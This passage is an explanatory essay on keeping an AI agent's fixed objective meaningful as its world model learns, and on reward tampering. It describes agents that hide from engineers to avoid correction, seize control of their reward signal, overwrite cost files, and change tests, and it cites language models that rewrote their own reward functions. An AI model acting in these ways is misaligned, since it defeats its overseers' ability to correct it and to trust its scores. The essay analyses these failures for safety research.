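Hibbard describes a toy environment with three variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". When the programmers write this phrase, it refers to nothing because the agent has no model yet. After a training period, the agent has very probably learned a model with exactly one hidden variable, and the phrase refers to that variable.

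In this approach, the description and the matching procedure stay fixed, but the part of the model they pick out can change. Suppose the robot's programmers had specified pain as "the feature that is high in these 100 recordings of people in pain". After the swap, the matching procedure would pick out feature 2, and the cost of the original scene would again be 10 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 9.1.

The result depends on the description fitting only one thing. If the people in all 100 recordings had slipped on wet floors, both features would be high. *Ontology identification* points out a similar ambiguity in pictures of diamonds, whose cause could be the diamond, the light reflecting off it, or the geological pressure that formed it. Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match several structures or none, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of a match. Much of the difficulty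 remains because Hibbard's paper assumes a matching algorithm exists and leaves its details to research on recognition.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc and Hibbard both start from something a programmer has written down. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the original version of human values is in people's own world models. Nobody can extract a person's world model as a set of tables, so de Blanc's method can't be applied to it.

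People's values are about things in their models of the world, such as friends and trees, rather than about their sensations. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago can want the friend to be happy, and not just to believe it, even if they will never find out. Their values aren't directly about atoms or quantum fields either, since people cared about their friends before anyone had heard of those. But some of the things in a person's model may not exist, and it is unclear what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

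A person's values refer to things in that person's model of the world, and those things may not correspond to anything in the real world or in another model. An AI that used the person's model would inherit its mistakes and predict badly, but an AI that used its own model might find nothing in it that the person's values apply to.

Wentworth describes how an AI could go wrong by learning from people's reactions. It shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when they notice mass graves, which mostly appear in news photographs. The AI may learn that people prefer that mass killings stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could foresee the results, and some actions might not fit their concepts. For example, a premodern thinker's world model might not have had room for genetic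 engineering.

A fixed objective may still refer to the same thing after the world model changes. The concept of a tree, for example, picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth thinks an alien or an AI with a very different world model could still discover this pattern because it is useful for prediction.

### When two models must share a concept

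*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but whose models may explain them with different hidden variables. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his model looks like.

The answer involves two conditions. Under *mediation*, Alice's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so someone who knows it learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Under *redundancy*, either observation alone is enough to work out the variable. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example. Measuring any sizeable region reveals the temperature, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one region from the movements of molecules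 in a distant one.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, anyone who knows Bob's variable can calculate Alice's. Bob's variable must contain everything the two observations share, and Alice's variable is part of what they share because it can be worked out from either one.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his hidden variable, which satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's variable must then be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be computable from X₂ alone too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

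The theorem still works when the conditions hold only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's, is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and records which side came up more often in each batch. The batches nearly always agree, so the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the recorded result to within about 0.12 bits.

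The guarantee is much weaker for a concept like pain. Suppose people near the robot are in pain half the time, and that 80% of the time a person's face correctly shows whether they are in pain, as does their voice. Seeing a face leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Even with perfect mediation, the bound is 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty before any observation, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Another agent might still have the same concept of pain, but Alice couldn't be sure of it.

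Two models can also share a concept but represent it in different places. The theorem guarantees that some function connects the two variables, but it doesn't identify that function or limit its complexity. The robot's old and new encoders both represent pain and wetness perfectly, so they share both concepts, yet the frozen cost still gives 1.9 instead of 9.1. Natural latents therefore give us reason to expect that a translator can exist, but someone would still have to build it.

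### Whether trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a result, that learning systems will tend to discover natural latents, because a system with limited capacity benefits from using the smallest variable that connects its observations.

Work by Huh and colleagues (2024) on the Platonic representation hypothesis suggests that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. Such comparisons usually test whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. Swapping the positions of features within a network's representation leaves those similarities unchanged, so two networks could match perfectly on this test and still produce different values when the same frozen cost function is applied to their representations.

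Wentworth and Lorell also mention that engineers can successfully merge networks. This is weaker evidence, because merging usually combines networks that started as copies of the same original.

For a fixed objective, it matters more whether a single network's features keep their meaning as the network learns. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in language models before and after fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in the original training. A detector connected to such a neuron might therefore still work after an update. But fine-tuning is usually a much smaller change than years of learning in a changing building, and the study examined language models, not world models trained on video.

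Shone and Dunlap also tested how well single neurons work as detectors without any labelled examples. Neurons chosen by what activated them generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Researchers can therefore find some concepts in a network without training a detector, though with some loss of accuracy.

### What each remedy gives up

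Designers can try to keep an objective's meaning stable in several ways:

| Remedy | What stays the same | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Score raw sensor readings | The sensors' output | Goals about things the sensors can't show |
| Freeze the encoder | The code for any given image | New concepts |
| Slow the world model's learning | Most concepts, for a time | Quick adaptation |
| Anchor concepts to innate signals | The signal and the learning rule | Control over exactly what the concept covers |
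| Retrain a translator | The labelled examples | An objective with no trained parts |

An objective defined on raw sensor readings avoids the problem because learning doesn't change what a pixel measures. De Blanc finds this option unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent may manipulate the readings instead of changing the world. For example, an agent whose objective is to receive camera images of diamonds could put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera. A planner also has no sensor readings from the futures it considers, so the objective would again get its inputs from a learned component, which would have to predict the readings.

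Freezing the encoder, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, prevents the swap completely. The world model can keep learning how scenes change, but only in terms of the features it already has. If the encoder gives contented and sedated people the same code, the model will not learn to tell them apart from any later experience. In the extreme case, an agent explains every discovery in terms of an outdated ontology, like the diamond maximizer that could consider only indivisible atoms.

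Engineers could also keep the old encoder just for the cost function and train a new one for everything else. The planner would then have to predict future states in both encoders' representations, and the objective would still not benefit from anything the new encoder learned. In Byrnes's account, the brain has a similar arrangement, with a crude innate visual system beside the one that learns.

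Leventov treats immutability as a matter of degree. He would slow changes to the world model as well as the cost module, so that the critic, the monitoring tools and people's understanding of the system have time to catch up. The strictest limits would apply to the high levels of the world model, which hold the abstract concepts. He suggests that these levels might have to stay much the same for five years at a time, which he estimates is the least time people in general would need to get used to a new kind of mind.

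Slow learning helps only if somebody uses the time to find and correct errors. Suppose each new version of the robot mixes 5% of each feature into the other. The cost function gave a scene a score of 9.1. That score falls to 8.74 after one version, which might pass unnoticed, and to about 6.76 after ten. If engineers refit the cost function for every version, the errors won't build up, but the cost function is then no longer fixed. A five-year wait would also be expensive for a company whose competitors update their robots every few months.

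Byrnes's thought assessors avoid depending on any particular feature, because they learn to predict a fixed innate signal from whatever the world model currently represents. Suppose the robot has a fixed circuit that detects screams, and an assessor has learned to predict screams from feature 1. After the swap, the next few screams would teach the assessor to use feature 2 instead, without anyone having to notice the swap or label anything.

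But until those screams occur, the robot would misjudge people in pain. In defer-to-predictor mode, the assessor treats its own output as correct, so it could keep the wrong connection for a long time. It would also learn whatever predicts screams, so it would respond to fairground rides and miss people who suffer quietly. Many things that matter to people, such as consent, have no innate signal that a simple sensor could detect.

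A translator can cover such concepts if people can label them. Engineers would keep a library of recordings labeled for concepts such as pain and wet floors. After every update, they would run the recordings through the new encoder and train a small network to turn its output back into the old features. In the swap, the translator would learn to convert (0.1, 0.9) into (0.9, 0.1), and the frozen cost function would return 9.1. With little extra work, engineers can also use the library to check each update by running the cost function on every recording before and after it, and hold the update back if 9.1 has become 1.9.

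But the labels record what people noticed, so the translator could learn to report whether a person watching the video would think somebody was in pain, which is the mistake in Wentworth's example of the news photographs. Choosing the simplest translator that fits the labels might avoid this, but a reader commenting on *implications of automated ontology identification* objects that a faithful translation of a very large and sophisticated predictor may itself be complicated, so a strict preference for simplicity could exclude it.

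Newer tools can translate some of a network's activity into words without labeled examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a network's internal activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

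The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. If the first model wrote "wet" for pain and the second decoded "wet" as pain, the reconstruction could still be perfect. Both start as copies of the model being described, which probably helps the words keep their usual meanings.

In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another tool, which reads out the concepts a language model is using partway through its calculations. They present the work as preliminary, but the tool is more reliable than two earlier versions.

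Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of its faults. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

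A monitor can be useful even if it misses some problems. But if a robot's cost function received all its inputs through a translator of this kind, every decision would depend on the translator, and the robot's planner would tend to exploit the translator's mistakes.

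## Agents that can reach their own objective module

Keeping an objective module out of training stops the learning algorithm from changing it, but the agent's actions may still change it. The delivery robot might overwrite the file that holds its cost rule, cover the camera that supplies the rule's inputs, or talk an engineer into loosening the rule. AI safety researchers use the term reward tampering for raising the score by interfering with the objective module or its inputs instead of doing the intended task. Tampering can defeat even a rule that would score every situation correctly if the rule and its inputs were left alone. The robot arm that opened the wrong drawer wasn't tampering, because it didn't interfere with its camera or detector.

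### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau described a simple version of the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a device between the world and the agent's sensors, called the delusion box, which the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes. They asked which of four agents would use it. All four are based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power.

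The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can set the box to show 1 forever. Let P be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box earns more than P on average. Not trying it earns less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, because in a world without a box the agent could at best earn 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

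P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work gives a reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work gives 0.9, the agent will use the box by the time it is 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work can delay the switch but not prevent it.

The goal-seeking agent is closer to a design with a hardwired cost. A fixed function checks its observations and returns 1 when they show that the goal has been reached, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose a convincing fake takes 3 observations and the real task takes 8 steps. The agent will use the box to fool its own unchanged goal function by the time P exceeds 2³⁻⁸, or about 3%.

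The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, because it can program the box to produce observations it predicts perfectly. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for general AI. But it would have no reason to do a task such as delivering parcels, and its objective doesn't protect the people it studies.

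Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box could be dangerous in environments that can rewrite its code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged, because the box provides the maximum reward for as long as the agent survives. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Some of their arguments are informal, and they analyse ideal agents rather than trained ones.

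### Changing the rule or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two kinds. In one, called reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes its reward or interferes with how people update it. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update.

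In input tampering, the rule stays the same but the agent gives it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

Tampering with the reward rule is an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent is able to tamper and doing so would increase its reward. Diagrams of cause and effect can help rule this out. If no chain of causes runs from the agent's actions, through the reward rule, to the score it is maximizing, the agent has no reason to change the rule. If there is such a chain, the agent may have a reason to change the rule, but the diagram alone can't prove that it does.

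### Judging the future by the present rule

One example is a small grid where an agent can push two rocks and a diamond into a goal area. People want the diamond, but the starting rule mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for the diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the rule to −1 for each rock and +1 for the diamond. The floor also has two switches, one that reverses the value of rocks and one that reverses the value of diamonds.

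An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so it uses the switches to make every object worth +1, then collects all three for a score of 3.

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent scores predicted futures with its present rule, even futures in which the rule has changed. Making diamonds worth +1 then gains it nothing, because the present rule still gives a diamond −1. But its behaviour also depends on what it assumes about its own later actions:

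| What the agent assumes | Score if it passes the user | Score if it avoids the user | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correction, it will follow the new rule | −1 | 2 | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It will always follow its present rule | 2 | 2 | Passes the user, then collects the diamond |

The first agent correctly predicts that a correction would lead it to collect the diamond, which its present rule counts as a loss. The second agent wrongly expects to keep collecting rocks, so it has no reason to avoid the user and is easier to correct.

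The same motive could affect the delivery robot in the ladder example. With weights of 2 for harm and 1 for delay, squeezing past a ladder costs 2 and waiting costs 4. Engineers want to raise the harm weight to 5 so that the robot will wait. If the robot foresees this change and expects to meet 100 ladders, it will calculate, using its present weights, a total cost of 400 with the change and 200 without it. It would therefore accept a cost of 10 to hide from the engineers. Hiding would keep the intrinsic cost unmodified, as LeCun demands, even though that cost is wrong.

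A robot that ignores the effects of a correction wouldn't hide, but it also wouldn't protect its rule from accidents. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), earlier work by Everitt and others found that such an agent might modify itself out of indifference. Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects the rule or that people can change it.

Both versions also assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption could fail if people can inspect the objective module, which is one reason to keep it separate. If engineers give the robot more freedom when its rule looks safe, the robot has a reason to change what they read.

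Another remedy is to have the agent treat the users' intended rule as an unknown fact and their corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, an agent that trusted the user would go to the user as soon as possible. However, this design no longer relies on a fixed rule. The agent might also interrogate people forcefully to learn what they want, or ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

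LeCun's planner already judges future states by the present rule, because it applies its own cost module to the states it predicts. Like the agent that accepts correction, it also plans a whole sequence of actions as if it would carry them all out. But the critic could bring back the motive to resist correction. After engineers raise the harm weight, the cost module assigns each ladder a cost of 4 instead of 2. A critic trained on records of these costs could learn that visits to the workshop lead to higher costs, and the planner would then start avoiding the workshop.

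MuZero is closer to the ordinary agent in the grid. If it happened to overwrite its reward file and received high numbers, further training would teach its reward predictor to expect high numbers from overwriting the file again.

### Scoring beliefs instead of images

An agent that judges outcomes by its present rule can still tamper with its inputs. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent can see only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera lens. If the rule counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, the agent can raise the count by filling its view with these pictures.

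A goal-image planner like V-JEPA 2-AC could have the same weakness. If a robot arm held the goal photograph in front of its camera, the distance between the current and goal states might fall almost to zero, even though the frozen encoder and the fixed distance rule were both working as designed.

Hibbard proposed applying the rule to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds can remember doing so. Its world model has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what the camera will show when the pictures come off. A rule applied to this information would not count the fakes.

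For this to work, the latent state must contain the relevant facts, and the rule must interpret them correctly. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate world model, but adds that an agent with a bad one will have simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

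Belief-based rules can also give an agent a reason to resist learning. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that foresees a change in its representations, like the swap of pain and wetness, that would reverse what its fixed rule encourages. The agent may try to stop engineers from updating its world model, or try to change the rule to match the update. Changing the rule to match would preserve what it means, but the agent would have to edit its own objective module.

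### The argument that advanced agents would seize control of their reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider agents that have to learn their goal from observations. They argue that such an agent can never rule out that the goal is the reward signal itself.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The number on the box and the number the camera reads have always been the same, so the agent can explain its past rewards as equal to either one.

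The agent can find out which explanation is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the number on the box can't be what determines its reward. The best long-term plan is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen argues that the agent would keep using resources to make its control slightly more secure, for example by defending the camera against comets, and would leave people without what they need to live.

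The argument relies on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with a very strong preference for the explanation its designers intended.
4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it control of its reward.
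6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

Some agents don't satisfy all six. A chess program would probably never consider that people on Earth are running the game on a computer, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler explanation. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has little to gain from experiments.

Designers might try to teach the agent the intended explanation by putting paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to cancel the reward. Cohen replies that the agent could still conclude that reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Making the unintended explanation more complicated might eventually lead the agent to disregard it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

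In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives a deliberately optimistic estimate of a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without precautions against this problem would violate at least one of the assumptions. This estimate is a personal judgment, and the argument depends much more on such judgments than on the magic box. In particular, an agent can have a reason to seize control without being able to do it.

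The argument applies more directly to agents that learn their goals from rewards or user feedback, such as those Silver and Sutton propose, than to LeCun's agent, which has the cost function itself and doesn't have to infer what a signal means. But if the cost function depends only on what the camera shows, LeCun's agent could have a motive to control the camera even if it had no doubt about its goal.

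### Whether trained agents seek reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects that reward mainly serves to change an agent during training, and that the trained agent needn't care about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are probably about trash and bins. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself, but it would also understand that this would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up trash. If it cares about trash, this is a reason not to press the button, much as people avoid an addictive drug because of what it would do to them.

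Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimizers. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making them want it above everything else. In training, selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward, such as a clean floor.

Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to use the score to work out what counts as success and then aim for it if it is to do well. Cohen thinks an agent that learned this strategy would use it elsewhere too.

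This shows that a versatile agent may need to use reward as evidence, but not that it would choose to tamper. A person learning a new game also watches the score but may refuse to cheat. If training never offers a chance to cheat, an agent that wants to win and one that wants a high score behave identically, like the CoinRun agents before the researchers moved the coin. Only their behaviour when cheating becomes possible can distinguish them.

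Turner's argument mainly concerns model-free agents. He accepts that AIXI would seek reward, so his argument doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau. He also now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. His argument matters less for a planner with its own objective module, because the planner consults the module whenever it compares plans. The designer then has to know whether the planner applies the module's current rule to predicted states or predicts what the module will output after the agent has changed it.

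### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can reset coded needs that resemble LeCun's intrinsic drives. In a small grid world, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had needs to explore, grasp and open things. Each need h started at 0.5 and could grow over time, and the agent earned

reward = D before the step − D after the step, where D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

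Some agents also had an action that set all the needs to 0. D starts at 0.75, so using this action on the first step earns a reward of 0.75. Repeating it can't raise the total reward from needs above 0.75, because the agent loses reward when the needs grow back. For example, if they grow until D is 0.05, the agent loses 0.05, and another reset only restores that amount. Reaching the goal earns a separate reward of up to 1, so the best plan is to reset once or twice and still finish the task.

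Agents trained with PPO didn't learn this plan. With the reset action, they solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents with the reset action ended up choosing actions almost at random. In one setting, agents that could reset their needs solved the task in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents with no coded needs.

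The limit on the reward therefore removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the agents abandoned it anyway. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run, while one of 0.01 restored it in only 3 of 20. Designers can set such a penalty only if they know the shortcut exists and can detect its use.

These agents were model-free, so the result applies most directly to a policy trained by trial and error on a fixed objective. A planner with an accurate world model should find the better plan. In a simplified grid, the best behaviour Metoyer calculated included one or two resets and still reached the goal. But Metoyer didn't train a planner with a learned world model, and such a planner might misjudge what follows a reset.

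*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) then tested whether a search could find more resistant drives. An evolutionary method adjusted twelve numbers that determined which events the agent found rewarding and how quickly its needs returned. Agents with the selected drives averaged a success rate of 82.9% during training. When agents trained with the same drives and a free reset action, the rate fell to 13.6%.

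Dupoux and colleagues propose finding an agent's drives through simulated evolution. This search would not select for resistance to a shortcut that was missing from its environments. Adding known shortcuts to the simulations might help, but it wouldn't necessarily protect against new ones.

### Language models that change their scores

Language models have also tampered with their scores in experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts in new environments, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. According to the review, the artificial series of environments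 may not resemble ordinary training.

A model that grades its own work can influence its reward without access to the code. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines this arrangement. According to Metoyer's summary, the models inflated their grades when those grades determined their reward. The closest equivalent in a robot would be an objective module that relied on the robot's own report that it had delivered a parcel.

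Coding agents often work on the same computer as the tests that score them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways an agent can earn reward without doing the task properly, including changing the tests or the program that checks them. It argues that securing the computer beforehand can't prevent all such shortcuts, because they depend on what the agent decides to do. It therefore also recommends reviewing each agent's commands and edits.

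These language models don't consult a separate objective module while working, so tampering during training affects them by changing what they learn. A robot that altered its cost module could behave differently from its next plan onwards. The experiments therefore show that trained models can find and use access to their scoring, but not how often a planner with a fixed cost would choose to do so.

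The protective measures transfer to robots more easily. In *Maco-RL* (2026), developers isolated the test files and restored the originals so that an agent's changes couldn't affect its final score. Robot engineers could store the cost rule where the robot can't write to it and reload it before every plan. That would protect the file, but it wouldn't uncover a blocked camera or stop the robot from persuading an engineer to change the original.
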